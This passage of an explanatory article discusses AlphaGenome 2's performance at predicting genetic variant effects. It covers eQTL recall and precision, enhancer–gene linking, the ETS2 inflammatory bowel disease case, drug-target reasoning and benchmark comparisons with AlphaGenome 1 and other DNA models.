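AlphaGenome 2 had a recall of 30%, compared with 16% for AlphaGenome 1. AlphaGenome 1 had been fine-tuned on some single-cell data, so the gap can't be simply due to a complete lack of such data. But AlphaGenome 2 was trained on many more single-cell datasets and also uses early conditioning, and the two recall figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

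Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 also outperformed specialised single-cell models, a group that includes scooby and Decima, at predicting the effects of eQTLs.

Лищук (2026), in *Google DeepMind представила модель для предсказания эффектов вариантов генов AlphaGenome 2*, gives a second pair of figures from the company's announcement, 43% for AlphaGenome 2 and 23% for AlphaGenome 1. Лищук uses the phrase "direct effects of genes" without defining it, but the figures most likely concern the direction of a variant's effect, that is, whether the altered letter raises or lowers the gene's expression. Gayoso and colleagues list direction of effect among the outputs of their variant scores. A prediction has the right direction if the model's score has the same sign as the slope *b* in the eQTL study.

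The two figures may be a kind of recall that counts only confident predictions. They can't be the plain share of eQTLs with the right direction, because guessing would be right about half the time. Researchers could, for example, raise the confidence cut-off until nine in ten of the remaining predictions had the right direction, then report the share of all eQTLs that remained. On that reading, AlphaGenome 2 would give a trustworthy direction for 430 of 1,000 eQTLs and AlphaGenome 1 for 230. Anyone comparing these figures with another model's would need to know the exact rule.

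Predicting the direction of a variant's effect is easier than finding the causal variant, because the researcher already knows that the variant has an effect. The direction is also useful in drug development, because it indicates whether a drug should block or boost the gene's product.

Gayoso and colleagues also report a substantial advance in predicting how variants affect chromatin accessibility. TenK10K includes data suited to testing these predictions. In *Genetic variants shape single-cell chromatin accessibility and disease risk*, Xue, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured accessibility in 3.5 million immune cells. They found variants associated with the accessibility of 100,483 of the 440,996 stretches of open DNA they tested (23%).

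Accessibility is a cleaner test of a sequence model than expression. A variant that changes accessibility often lies inside the stretch of DNA that opens or closes, so the model needs only the sequence around it. To predict an effect on expression, the model must also predict which gene the stretch controls and how strongly. A model that did well on accessibility and badly on expression would probably have learned local patterns but not long-range connections to genes.

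### What 30% recall means in practice

Suppose that a test contains 1,000 causal variants, a number chosen for illustration and not taken from the TenK10K test. At 90% precision, AlphaGenome 2 would find 300 of them and also flag about 33 non-causal variants. The fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 would find 160 and flag about 18 non-causal ones. AlphaGenome 2 would therefore flag nearly twice as many variants, and a flag from either model would be equally likely to be correct.

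This reliability holds only for the mix of cases in the test. If the test also has 1,000 non-causal variants, the 33 false finds amount to 3.3% of them. Now suppose that the cut-off and this error rate stay the same while the number of non-causal variants changes:

| Non-causal variants | True finds | False finds | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 3 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 33 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 330 | 48% |
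| 100,000 | 300 | 3,300 | 8% |

The model is equally good in every row, but with 10,000 non-causal variants, more than half of the variants it flags are not causal. Researchers could raise the cut-off to restore 90% precision, but the model would then find fewer than 300 causal variants.

The results of scanning a whole region would resemble those at the bottom of the table. Google DeepMind scored nearly 7 million common and trait-associated variants, or about 4,700 in the two million letters around a typical gene. At an error rate of 3.3%, the model would flag about 155 non-causal variants there, and it would have a 30% chance of flagging a given causal one. The real error rate would probably be lower, since many variants in the region lie far from any regulatory sequence and are easy to dismiss. Even so, a researcher with no other evidence should not assume a flag is 90% reliable.

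The model is more useful after fine-mapping has narrowed the field. Suppose that two variants are always inherited together, so each has a probability of 0.5, and that the model flags one of them. With the error rates from the balanced example, the probability that the flagged variant is the causal one rises to:

(0.30 × 0.967) ÷ (0.30 × 0.967 + 0.033 × 0.70) ≈ 0.93

The first product is the chance of flagging only the causal variant, and 0.033 × 0.70 is the chance of flagging only the other one. AlphaGenome 2 would flag exactly one variant in about 31% of such pairs, and the fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 in about 17%. For most pairs, neither model would flag either variant, so the researcher would be no closer to knowing which one is causal. This calculation assumes that the model's errors on the two variants are independent, which is optimistic for variants close together in the same enhancer.

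Fine-mapping programs can also use such evidence directly. *Integration of Expression QTLs with fine mapping via SuSiE* describes SuSiE², a version of the method for diseases that replaces the equal starting probabilities of 1/*p* with probabilities from an eQTL analysis. Researchers could set the starting probabilities from a sequence model's scores in the same way, so that even a score below the cut-off would have some effect on the results.

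### Why the model misses 70% of causal variants

The strict cut-off explains some of the misses. The model may predict the right direction and a modest effect for a causal variant, but if too many non-causal variants get scores of the same size, the cut-off has to exclude them all to keep precision at 90%. The modest score could still help a researcher comparing only three candidates. However, a perfect model would find every causal variant at 90% precision, so the cut-off causes misses only because the model's scores for causal and non-causal variants overlap.

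This overlap is not surprising, since AlphaGenome 1 predicted the direction of effects on GTEx much better than their size. Finding causal variants depends on predicting size well, because researchers rank variants by how large a change the model predicts.

Wrong labels probably account for a small part of the misses. If the variants labelled causal in a test have an average probability of 0.95 of being causal, and these probabilities are accurate, then about 50 in 1,000 are not causal and a good model should leave them unflagged. That would explain at most 50 of the 700 misses. For wrong labels to explain half of the misses, 35% of the variants labelled causal would have to be non-causal neighbours.

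Fine-mapping could be that overconfident in some regions. If the real cause is a long repeat or a deletion that the researchers didn't test, the method will attribute the effect to the single-letter variant most strongly correlated with it. Whole-genome sequencing reduces this risk because it detects variants that older methods inferred statistically or missed.

Labelling errors among the non-causal variants can do more harm, because they can make measured recall understate how well a model identifies causal variants. If 10,000 variants labelled non-causal each have a 1% chance of being causal, about 100 of them are causal. If the model correctly flags 30 of these, they count as false finds. With 300 true finds, 90% precision allows only about 33 false ones, which leaves room for about three real errors. The researchers would have to raise the cut-off and lose many true finds. This is an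 extreme case, since most variants in the non-causal group have a probability far below 1%.

The rest, probably the largest part, are real errors by the model. Some causal variants may act through steps that are hard to predict from DNA. *Genetic regulation of cell type–specific chromatin accessibility shapes immune function*, an earlier version of the TenK10K accessibility study, reports 31,688 candidate regulatory elements where signals for accessibility and expression coincide. In 52.5% of them, the researchers found evidence that the variant changes expression by changing accessibility. In some of the others, the variant may act on a step that accessibility doesn't reflect, such as how long the RNA lasts, or the data may have been too weak to show the connection.

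A variant's distance from its gene is another likely source of error. Alegbe, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-type-resolved genetic variation shapes inflammatory bowel disease risk*, mapped eQTLs in gut and blood samples from 421 people. The eQTLs they found in particular cell types tended to lie farther from their genes than those in whole tissue. To predict the effect of a distant variant, a model has to identify the enhancer, predict whether it is active in that cell type and link it to the right gene. A mistake at any step can make the model miss the effect.

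Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by calculating recall separately for variants grouped by causal probability and by effect size. If wrong labels were the main problem, recall should be clearly higher for variants with a probability of 0.99 than for those just above 0.9. If small effects near the cut-off were the main problem, recall should rise steeply with measured effect size. Misses among variants with large effects and near-certain labels would have to be model errors, and laboratories could edit those variants in cells to find out what the model failed to capture.

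A breakdown by cell type would be just as informative. If AlphaGenome 2's advantage were largest for effects confined to one or a few cell types, that would be stronger evidence that it uses the description of the cell.

### What a test in blood says about other tissues

Immune cells from blood are relevant to many diseases. *澳研究团队揭示16种疾病相关遗传特征* (薛 and 李, 2026) reports that the TenK10K researchers connected nearly 1,500 genes with 16 diseases, including cancers, autoimmune diseases and neurological diseases. The 30% figure is direct evidence of how well the model works for variants that act in resting blood cells.

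The figure is less informative about activated immune cells, which can have eQTLs that are undetectable at rest. *Genetic susceptibility shaped by biological state* describes such eQTLs in monocytes, a kind of white blood cell. A test on resting cells could label such a variant non-causal, so a model that predicted its effect in activated cells would get no credit for that in this test.

Tests in blood give only indirect evidence about brain or heart cells. Some of what a model has learned about transcription factors in blood carries over to these cells, but the tests can't show whether it has correctly learned the factors and enhancers that only neurons or heart muscle cells use. Laboratories have also profiled blood far more thoroughly than most tissues, so the model's performance there may be close to its best.

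Smaller tests are possible in other tissues. Felici and colleagues describe eQTL studies of eight brain cell types, and one study of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, that found cell-type-level eQTLs for about 10,000 genes. The gut samples of Alegbe and colleagues could provide another test.

But fewer donors make the labels less certain. The value of *z* grows with the square root of the number of donors, so an eQTL with a *z* of 10 among TenK10K's 1,925 donors would, all else equal, have a *z* of about 4.7 among 421. If a neighbouring variant had a correlation of 0.95 with the causal one, the causal variant's probability would fall from 0.99 to about 0.75, which is too low to count as causal in a typical benchmark. A test in gut or brain would therefore have fewer causal variants and favour the strongest effects even more, so recall on it would not be directly comparable with the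 figure for blood.

All donors in TenK10K's first phase were of European ancestry, so variants that are common elsewhere but rare in Europeans are missing from the test or have too few carriers for reliable labels. Changing a DNA letter should usually have the same biochemical effect in everyone, which is an advantage for a model that works from sequence. Cuomo and colleagues call for larger samples with more varied ancestry, other tissues and people with diseases. They also had no independent dataset of similar size to check whether they had overestimated effects. *Federated single cell QTL meta analysis reveals novel disease mechanisms*, which covers 2,032 people, could provide a partial check on both the eQTLs and the model's recall. It reports 14,985 fine-mapped loci, but for only six broad immune cell types, and any donors it shares with TenK10K would make the check less independent.

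## Tracing a disease variant to a gene and a cell type

A geneticist trying to explain a disease usually starts from a region of the genome that a GWAS has linked to it. To find the mechanism, they must work out which variant in the region is causal, which enhancer it changes, which gene that enhancer controls, whether the variant raises or lowers that gene's expression, and in which cells this happens. AlphaGenome 2 can help with each step but can't complete any of them alone.

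| Question | What AlphaGenome 2 contributes | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Which variant? | A separate predicted effect for each candidate | The list of candidates and their probabilities, from a GWAS and fine-mapping |
| Which enhancer? | Predicted accessibility, histone marks and factor binding with each letter | Measurements in the cells themselves, or an experiment that edits the letter |
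| Which gene, and up or down? | The predicted change in expression of each gene in the window | Experiments that silence the enhancer, and which letter raises the disease risk |
| Which cells? | The same predictions, repeated for each condition | Knowledge of which cells take part in the disease |

For a given condition, the two runs that score a variant cover both the chromatin around it and all the genes nearby, so the model doesn't work through these questions in order. Suppose a region has seven candidate variants and 20 genes, all inside one window, and a researcher wants to compare 300 conditions. Running all eight versions of the DNA (the reference and one for each variant) in every condition takes 2,400 runs and produces 42,000 expression scores. A few of those scores will be large by chance, so picking the largest may give the wrong variant, gene or cell type.

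### From a list of candidates to one enhancer

The length of the candidate list matters a great deal. Suppose that fine-mapping gives seven variants equal probabilities and that AlphaGenome 2 flags exactly one. Suppose also that it flags 30% of causal variants and 3.3% of the others, as in the balanced example based on its TenK10K result. The probability that the flagged variant is causal is then:

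(0.30 × 0.967⁶) ÷ (0.30 × 0.967⁶ + 6 × 0.70 × 0.033 × 0.967⁵) ≈ 0.68

With two candidates, the same calculation gave 0.93. The model's error rates are the same in both cases, but with seven candidates there are six chances of a false flag instead of one.

Comparing populations can shorten the list of candidate variants. Two variants that always occur together in Europeans may occur separately in people of African ancestry, whose genomes are more diverse, so a GWAS in both groups could separate their effects. Few such studies exist. Newzroom dot Africa's *DeepMind says new AlphaGenome 2 predicts how single-letter DNA changes matter* (2026) cites a review in *Frontiers in Genetics*, which found that over 90% of the GWAS published by 2023 covered people of European descent. A causal variant that is rare in Europeans may never make the list.

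A variant that stands out may change an enhancer or merely lie in one. AlphaGenome 2 predicts how open the surrounding DNA is with each letter and which transcription factors bind there. A laboratory can check the prediction in people who carry both letters, one on each copy of the chromosome. Both copies sit in the same nuclei, so age, diet and illness affect them equally. If 70 of 100 DNA fragments from the open enhancer carry the risk letter, instead of the 50 expected by chance, the copy with that letter is almost certainly more open. Neighbouring variants on the same copy could also cause the difference, so this comparison doesn't remove the problem of linkage disequilibrium. To separate the variants' effects, the laboratory has to edit one letter at a time or test short pieces of DNA in a reporter assay.

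### Linking an enhancer to its gene

An enhancer–gene link means that a particular enhancer raises the activity of a particular gene in a particular cell type. To predict a link with a sequence model, researchers can scramble the enhancer's letters in the input and run the model again:

link score = log₂(prediction with enhancer scrambled ÷ prediction with enhancer intact)

If scrambling the enhancer lowers one gene's predicted expression from 40 to 28, that gene's score is −0.51. If a neighbouring gene goes from 100 to 99, its score is about −0.01, and the researcher would link the enhancer to the first gene. Another method takes less compute. It calculates how sensitive the gene's predicted expression is to each letter in the window, then adds up the sensitivities within each enhancer. One calculation covers every enhancer around the gene, but it measures the effect of tiny changes, which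 can differ from the effect of losing the whole enhancer.

Laboratories find which genes an enhancer controls by silencing the enhancer in living cells. In the usual method, CRISPR interference, a guide molecule brings a disabled DNA-cutting enzyme to the enhancer. The enzyme carries a protein that closes the chromatin around it. If a gene's expression then drops, the enhancer was probably increasing it.

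These experiments can also give wrong results. The silencing protein can affect a promoter close to the enhancer, which produces a false link. Two enhancers can compensate for each other, so silencing either one alone has little effect. Silencing an enhancer can also change a second gene's expression indirectly, if the protein made by the enhancer's target gene controls that second gene.

Few of the pairs that laboratories test are true links. In the K562 experiments that Gschwind and colleagues combined, only 4.5% were. A method that never predicted a link would be right for 95.5% of those pairs but find no links, so researchers compare methods by precision and recall, as they do for causal variants. Picking pairs at random would give a precision of 4.5%, or about one true link in every 22 picks.

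The simplest way to link an enhancer is to choose the nearest gene. This is a reasonable first guess, because stretches of DNA touch less often the farther apart they are. But the nearest gene may be silent in the relevant cells, or it may have so many other enhancers that losing one hardly matters. The activity-by-contact model, a widely used method, takes the other enhancers into account. It estimates an enhancer's share of a gene's total input:

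share = (activity × contact) ÷ (sum of activity × contact over all the gene's regulatory elements)

In the following example, the enhancer has an activity of 10, and contact is 1 divided by the distance in thousands of letters.

| | Gene X | Gene Y |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the enhancer | 80,000 letters | 290,000 letters |
| Activity × contact for this enhancer | 0.125 | 0.034 |
| Activity × contact for the gene's other elements | 5 | 0.2 |
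| This enhancer's share | 2% | 15% |

The enhancer touches gene X more than three times as often as gene Y. But without it, gene X would lose only 2% of its input and gene Y would lose 15%, so a variant in this enhancer would mostly affect gene Y, even though it is farther away.

Gschwind and colleagues trained ENCODE-rE2G, the statistical model behind their encyclopedia, on the results of silencing experiments. They tested it on eQTLs and on 569 fine-mapped GWAS variants that other evidence had linked to a probable causal gene. ENCODE-rE2G needs accessibility measurements from the cell type being studied. It also treats each enhancer as a unit, so it can link an enhancer to a gene but can't predict what a single changed letter does, whereas a sequence model can do both.

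AlphaGenome 1's developers reported that it came close to ENCODE-rE2G on the K562 experiments without training on any of them. Gayoso and colleagues describe AlphaGenome 2's linking of enhancers to genes as state of the art. They report that it outperforms both a fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 and specialised single-cell models on distant enhancers, which are the hardest to link and the ones for which choosing the nearest gene fails most often.

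This result is less certain to extend to other cells, because most silencing experiments use K562 or a few other cell lines. Laboratories have also measured K562 more thoroughly than almost any other kind of human cell, so sequence models have plenty of training data for it. Geneticists most need links in cells such as neurons or gut macrophages, where few experiments exist to check them. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, Nagai and Koo, 2026) lists rigorous evaluation against silencing and similar experiments on distant enhancers as one of the gaps that remained for AlphaGenome 1. AlphaGenome 2's better score narrows that gap, but more experiments in ordinary human cells would narrow it more.

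### *ETS2* and inflammatory bowel disease

James Lee's group at the Francis Crick Institute in London carried out all four steps experimentally for one region of chromosome 21 (Stankey, Bourges and colleagues, 2024, *A disease-associated gene desert directs macrophage inflammation through ETS2*). Geneticists had first linked the region to disease more than ten years earlier, and it predisposes people to five inflammatory diseases, including inflammatory bowel disease. But it lies in a gene desert, a long stretch of DNA without genes, so it wasn't obvious which gene was involved.

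*The role of ETS2 in macrophage inflammation*, the group's review of its findings, reports that the region contains a super-enhancer (a dense cluster of enhancers) specific to monocytes and macrophages. Macrophages are immune cells that swallow microbes and release inflammatory signals, and many develop from monocytes in the blood. The version of the DNA that raises disease risk makes the super-enhancer stronger. A pioneer transcription factor, which can attach to closed DNA and help open it, binds there more than to the other version, and the chromatin becomes more accessible.

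The super-enhancer controls *ETS2*, a gene about 290,000 letters away. *PSMG1* is much closer, so anyone following the nearest-gene rule would have studied the wrong gene.

Lee's group then disrupted *ETS2* in macrophages from human donors. The cells lost much of their ability to carry out their main inflammatory functions, and several pathways involved in macrophage activation became less active. Raising the level of *ETS2* made the same pathways more active, with a stronger effect at higher levels, and the cells came to resemble macrophages in diseased tissue, such as the inflamed gut. *ETS2* is therefore both necessary and sufficient for these inflammatory responses.

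Google DeepMind later gave AlphaGenome 2 seven candidate variants from the region. 文婷 reports that the model identified the right one and correctly predicted the gene and the type of immune cell. According to Лищук, it also correctly predicted that the variant makes *ETS2* overactive in gut macrophages. Lee told *Nature* that the calculation took 30 minutes, while his group's experiments had taken a year and a half.

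The two durations cover different work. The 30-minute analysis started from a list of seven variants, which depended on GWAS researchers comparing the DNA of many thousands of people. The 30 minutes also exclude the years laboratories spent making the measurements used to train the model. AlphaGenome 2 traced the variant to *ETS2* in macrophages but didn't establish what *ETS2* does there. To find that out, Lee's group had to disrupt the gene and overexpress it in living cells. The time saved is still considerable, because a laboratory that had the prediction at the outset could have started with one variant, one gene and one cell type.

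### What a case with a known answer shows

The model is unlikely to have memorised the answer, because it trained on reference genomes and laboratory measurements, not on lists of disease variants and the genes they affect. Luck is also a poor explanation, because a random choice among seven variants, 20 genes, two directions and ten broad groups of cells would be entirely right once in 2,800 tries. The *ETS2* case is good evidence that the model can trace a variant over a long distance to the right gene in the right cells.

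A successful example in a region whose mechanism is already known is poor evidence of how often the model succeeds. If the model gets the full answer in 30% of such regions and its developers try ten, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, and developers naturally present the cases that worked. Knowing the answer also affects how researchers read the predictions. A researcher who knows that macrophages matter will look at the macrophage predictions first, and may discount a similar score in another cell type.

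In a prospective test, researchers would record their predictions before anyone knows the answer and then do the experiments. They would choose the regions by a fixed rule and count the regions where the model predicts nothing. Fifty regions would be enough for a useful estimate. If 30 of the predictions were correct, the success rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%. They could also record what the nearest-gene rule and ENCODE-rE2G predict for the same regions, since a 60% success rate would be less impressive if the nearest gene were right in half of them.

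The discovery of the *DNM1* splicing variant came closer to this, because the predictions preceded the laboratory confirmation. But that variant affects splicing within the gene, so the case doesn't test whether the model can link a distant enhancer to a gene in the right cell type.

### Severe COVID-19, type 2 diabetes and other traits

In another example, Google DeepMind started from cells rather than a known mechanism. The company gave AlphaGenome 2 single-cell data that the model had not been trained on, from a study of an mRNA COVID-19 vaccine. Лищук reports that the model distinguished vaccine-activated T cells from resting ones. It also predicted that a variant associated with severe COVID-19 disturbs gene activity more in the activated cells.

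This example tests a part of the method that the *ETS2* case doesn't, because the important difference is between two states of one cell type. A researcher who used only a general T cell condition might have seen a weak effect and dismissed the variant. But T cells activated by a vaccine are only a stand-in for the cells of a severely ill patient, whose lungs may contain many other kinds of activated cells. The variant could affect the disease mainly through one of those. Editing it in T cells and comparing its effect before and after activation would show whether the prediction is right, but not whether the variant worsens the illness through T cells.

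文婷 reports that Google DeepMind has also applied the model to type 2 diabetes, to narrow down variants and find the genes and cells they affect. The disease is a natural choice because some of its variants affect the pancreatic cells that make insulin, while others affect fat, muscle or the liver, which respond to it. A geneticist therefore has to identify the cell type separately for each genomic region. Few eQTL studies cover pancreatic cells, so predictions could add more there than in blood.

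Gayoso and colleagues say that AlphaGenome 2 can pinpoint causal variants at regions associated with complex traits, which many genes and the environment influence together. One obstacle they point out is that the variants found in eQTL studies differ systematically from those found in GWAS.

Natural selection is one likely reason for this difference. A variant that strongly changes the expression of a gene very important for health will often harm its carriers, so it rarely becomes common. Strong, common eQTLs therefore tend to affect genes whose expression can vary without much harm. GWAS can detect much weaker effects because they include far more people. A blood-pressure study that Newzroom dot Africa mentions included about 1.03 million Europeans, more than 500 times the number of donors in TenK10K's first phase. AlphaGenome 2's recall of 30% on eQTLs may therefore overstate the share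 of variants behind diseases that it would find.

### Seven million variants and an atlas of links

Gayoso and colleagues calculated two large sets of predictions in advance so that researchers don't have to run the model themselves. The first contains scores for nearly 7 million common and trait-associated variants, and the second is an atlas of enhancer–gene links across the genome. Both cover hundreds of human cell types.

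The variant scores are for geneticists who already have a GWAS result and want to see which genes each candidate variant in a region may affect, whether it raises or lowers their expression, and in which cells. The AlphaGenome Atlas has predictions from AlphaGenome 1 for all roughly 9 billion possible single-letter changes. The newer set covers less than a thousandth as many variants, but its scores are specific to cell types. Common variants are a sensible place to start because GWAS mostly find those.

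The atlas of links doesn't depend on any particular variant, so it can also help with rare ones. Suppose researchers suspect that a gene causes a disease and have sequenced the genomes of 10,000 patients and 10,000 healthy people. Each rare variant has too few carriers to test on its own, but if the atlas links five enhancers to the gene in the relevant cells, the researchers can compare how many people in each group have a rare variant in any of the five. Otherwise they would have to count variants across the million letters around the gene, where the many harmless variants would hide the effect of the harmful ones.

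Searching across many cell types also produces coincidental matches. In an average sample from the encyclopedia of Gschwind and colleagues, active enhancers cover 0.89% of the genome. If seven candidate variants were scattered at random, the chance that at least one lay in an active enhancer would be about 6% for one cell type and 71% for 20 unrelated ones (1 − 0.9911¹⁴⁰). With hundreds of cell types, a geneticist will nearly always find a variant in an active enhancer in at least one of them. It is safer to decide which cell types are plausible before searching.

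One way to identify the cell type is to use the whole GWAS. If variants associated with a disease fall in macrophage enhancers across the genome far more often than expected by chance, macrophages probably take part in the disease. This evidence comes from hundreds of regions, so it doesn't depend on the scores in the region the geneticist is trying to explain.

### From an effect on a gene to a cause of disease

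Even if AlphaGenome 2 correctly predicts that a variant raises a gene's expression in some cell type, the gene may have nothing to do with the disease. Many variants change gene expression without making anyone ill. The scored set has about 4,700 variants in the two million letters around a typical gene. If 2% of them affect some gene in some cell type, that is about 94 variants, and one of these could easily be inherited together with a different variant that causes the disease.

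Even when researchers know the causal variant, they can pick the wrong gene or cell type. Gschwind and colleagues found that an active enhancer has about 1.6 links to genes on average, so a variant in it may change the expression of two genes when only one matters to the disease. The variant may also act in several cell types, and the cells with the largest change in expression need not be the ones that cause the disease. It might also affect how an organ forms before birth but have no further effect by the time an adult falls ill.

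Geneticists sometimes use a variant to estimate how strongly a gene influences a disease:

effect of gene on disease = effect of variant on disease ÷ effect of variant on gene

Suppose a variant adds 0.10 to the natural logarithm of the odds of a disease and 0.25 to the base-2 logarithm of a gene's expression. The ratio is 0.4, so doubling the gene's expression would multiply the odds by about 1.5 (*e*⁰·⁴). An advantage of this approach is that illness can change a person's gene expression but not the DNA they inherited, so illness can't explain the variant's association with the disease. But the calculation assumes that the variant affects the disease only through this gene. If it also acts through a neighbouring gene, the estimate of 1.5 is wrong, and the first gene may have no effect on the disease.

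A sequence model can't test that assumption, because it predicts molecular measurements and has no information about who falls ill. Žiga Avsec, who leads Google DeepMind's genomics work, told Scientific American that working out from the genome how a disease will manifest is extremely hard and that AlphaGenome 1 "is not able to magically predict that." He presented the model as a way to narrow down the possible mutations and decide what to investigate first. The same applies to AlphaGenome 2, whose predictions are more specific but still about gene regulation.

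### Choosing a drug target

Drug developers mainly need to know the direction of a variant's effect. In the *ETS2* case, the risk variant makes the gene more active, and extra *ETS2* makes macrophages more inflammatory, so a drug should reduce *ETS2* activity. A wrong prediction could lead a company to develop a drug that makes the disease worse. The company would want to see an experiment like the one in which Lee's group disrupted *ETS2* before it started.

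The size of the variant's effect matters less. Common variants near *HMGCR*, the gene for the enzyme that statins block, change cholesterol levels only slightly, yet statins lower them much more. A drug can change a protein's activity much more than a common variant does, so a weak GWAS signal can still lead to a valuable target. This suits a model like AlphaGenome 1, which predicted the direction of an effect better than its size.

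Even the right gene may be hard to target with a drug. *ETS2* encodes a transcription factor, and most transcription factors lack a pocket that a small drug molecule could fit into. Stankey and colleagues therefore looked for drugs that act elsewhere in the pathway. They found that MEK inhibitors, which doctors already use against some cancers, had strong anti-inflammatory effects in macrophages and in gut samples from patients.

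However, MEK inhibitors act on many kinds of cells, and a person with bowel disease might have to take one for years. Knowing the cell type gives developers other options, such as delivering the drug mainly to macrophages, or disabling an enhancer that only those cells use, as Casgevy does to a *BCL11A* enhancer in blood cell precursors. The atlas of links could also help with safety. If it shows that the same enhancer supports a gene in heart muscle, developers know to test heart cells before trying the treatment in people. They still have to check when it shows no such link, because most of the links in the atlas are predictions that no laboratory has tested.

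## Errors that outside tests have found in such models

AlphaGenome 2 has been available only since November 2026, and independent researchers have mostly tested AlphaGenome 1 and its competitors. Their results are still relevant to AlphaGenome 2, which keeps much of its predecessor's design and was also trained on reference genomes. But the errors they found have several causes, and AlphaGenome 2 changes only some of those causes.

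### Telling two cell lines apart

Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026), in *BEND 2.0*, tested whether DNA models predict the effects of mutations well enough to guide experiments. One test used 128 regulatory elements, each about 200 letters long. A laboratory study had changed almost every letter of these elements, one at a time, and measured how strongly each version drove a reporter gene in K562 cells and in HepG2, a line of liver cancer cells. From the two measured effects of each mutation, Bjerregaard and colleagues calculated:

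mean = (effect in HepG2 + effect in K562) ÷ 2

difference = effect in HepG2 − effect in K562

The researchers computed a rank correlation between predictions and measurements within each element, then averaged over the elements so that no single element could dominate the result. AlphaGenome 1 reached 0.532 for the mean but only 0.398 for the difference. Nucleotide Transformer v3 reached 0.492 for the mean and 0.256 for the difference. AlphaGenome 1's predictions came from its ordinary tracks, while the researchers got Nucleotide Transformer's by fitting a linear formula to some of the laboratory data.

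Differences between cell lines are harder to predict partly because they are harder to measure. Subtracting one line's measurement from the other's removes the part of the effect that the lines share, which is often most of it, but keeps the random error of both, whereas averaging them cancels some of that error. Suppose the true effects in the two lines have a correlation of 0.8, and the error in each measurement has a quarter of the variance of the true effects. Even a perfect model's predictions would then have a correlation of only about 0.67 with the measured difference, compared with 0.94 with the measured mean.

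Noise can't be the whole explanation, because both models were tested on the same measurements, so noise alone would have lowered their correlations by the same proportion. AlphaGenome 1's correlation for the difference was 75% of its correlation for the mean, but Nucleotide Transformer's was only 52%. Predicting the mean mainly requires recognising patterns that matter in both lines, while predicting the difference also requires estimating how much each pattern matters in each line. Learning to make those estimates does little to reduce the training error.

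K562 and HepG2 should also be a fairly easy pair, because one comes from blood and the other from liver, and laboratories have measured both extensively. Two kinds of T cell differ much less, and models have less data on them.

Bjerregaard and colleagues used the same elements for two more tasks. In the first, they compared a mutation's effect on two versions of an element that differ at a single other letter. In the second, each model had to choose a mutation that raises expression in one cell line without changing it in the other. They scored each choice as the measured rise in the target line minus the size of any change in the other line, so leaving the DNA unchanged scores 0.

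| Model | Difference between cell lines (correlation) | Difference between DNA backgrounds (correlation) | Selective mutations (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome 1 | 0.398 | 0.260 | 0.384 |
| Enformer | 0.282 | 0.181 | 0.290 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v3 | 0.256 | 0.187 | 0.287 |
| Counts of short letter patterns | 0.211 | 0.032 | −0.097 |
| Evo 2 | 0.041 | 0.050 | −0.350 |

AlphaGenome 1 was the best of these models on all three tasks, but it could still be much better. Mutations chosen using one set of laboratory measurements and evaluated on another scored 0.603 higher than AlphaGenome 1's choices, and were better at 108 of 127 places in the genome. The model did worse when it had to find enhancers that are active in two or three of twelve cell types and silent in the rest. On average, the enhancers it chose were less active in the target cell type where they were weakest than in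 the non-target cell type where they were strongest.

AlphaGenome 1's predictions for some tissues also matched other tissues better than the correct ones. Bjerregaard and colleagues compared its predicted expression of 5,782 genes in each of 51 tissues with the measured expression in all 51. For 16 tissues, the closest match was a different tissue, even though the model had trained on data from GTEx, the project that supplied the measurements. When the researchers matched measurements from one half of the donors to those from the other half, they identified 99% of the tissues correctly.

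AlphaGenome 2 addresses this kind of error through early conditioning, which lets the network treat the same DNA pattern differently in each cell type. One result from BEND 2.0 suggests that this is the right part of the model to change. The researchers fitted a new linear formula to AlphaGenome 1's internal description of the DNA, and the correlation for the difference between cell lines rose only from 0.398 to 0.402. If the description had contained much more information about that difference, the new formula should have extracted it. The evidence is mixed, though, because a fitted formula raised the score for selective mutations from 0.384 to 0.515.

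It is unknown how much better AlphaGenome 2 performs on such elements. Gayoso and colleagues report that it distinguishes cell types more sharply, but they tested it on other data. The benchmark's elements are also unusual inputs for a model built to read a million letters, because they are so short that Bjerregaard and colleagues had to surround them with blank positions. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a model uses distant enhancers.

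In the benchmark, AlphaGenome 1's splicing predictions also correlated less closely with measured effects than those of SpliceAI, a specialist model from 2019. On 590,104 mutations in 466 genes, the correlation was 0.621 for AlphaGenome 1, or 0.650 with a fitted formula, and 0.674 for SpliceAI. AlphaGenome 2 predicts splicing separately for each condition, which should help with splicing that varies between tissues, but it has splicing data for fewer human conditions than AlphaGenome 1. A new test is needed to determine whether it outperforms SpliceAI.

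### When a promoter stops working

If a variant disables a promoter, AlphaGenome 1 might also predict the loss of activity at the promoter but fail to predict the drop in RNA along the rest of the gene. This possibility follows from the model's design and training and is not a test result.

In a cell, the copying machinery starts at the promoter and moves along the gene, so if it never starts, the cell makes no RNA from any part of the gene. AlphaGenome 1 calculates a separate value for each DNA letter from its description of that position and the surrounding DNA. Its design doesn't require the values along a gene to rise and fall together.

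The dependence of a gene's RNA on its promoter is also hard to learn from the training data. Exons, the pieces of a gene that remain in the RNA after splicing, have recognisable splice sites at their edges and often contain protein-coding patterns. In the reference genome, exons like these nearly always belong to a gene with an intact promoter. A network can therefore predict their RNA fairly accurately from the exons alone, without learning that the RNA depends on a promoter tens of thousands of letters away. If AlphaGenome 1 does this, it represents a gene partly as a row of separate pieces that usually occur together.

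The predicted effect of a variant could then be much too small. Suppose that a gene has ten exons of equal length, each with a predicted value of 40, and that a mutation in the promoter cuts the gene's true expression by 90%. If the model lowers the first exon to 4 but the other nine only to 36, the total falls from 400 to 328:

predicted score = log₂(328 ÷ 400) ≈ −0.29

true score = log₂(40 ÷ 400) ≈ −3.32

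The model predicts the right direction, but it predicts a drop of 18% when the loss is nearly total. Errors like this may help explain why AlphaGenome 1 predicted the direction of eQTL effects in GTEx much better than their size. They may also help explain why it predicted the size of effects on accessibility, which are usually local, better than the size of effects on expression. For a promoter variant, a researcher could also look at the CAGE track, which measures where RNA copies begin and so has its signal at the promoter.

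A prediction that a gene's RNA level stays the same when its promoter is disrupted would sometimes be correct, because many human genes have more than one promoter and a cell can keep making most of the transcript from another one. To know how far the RNA level should drop, researchers would need to disrupt the promoter in living cells and measure the RNA.

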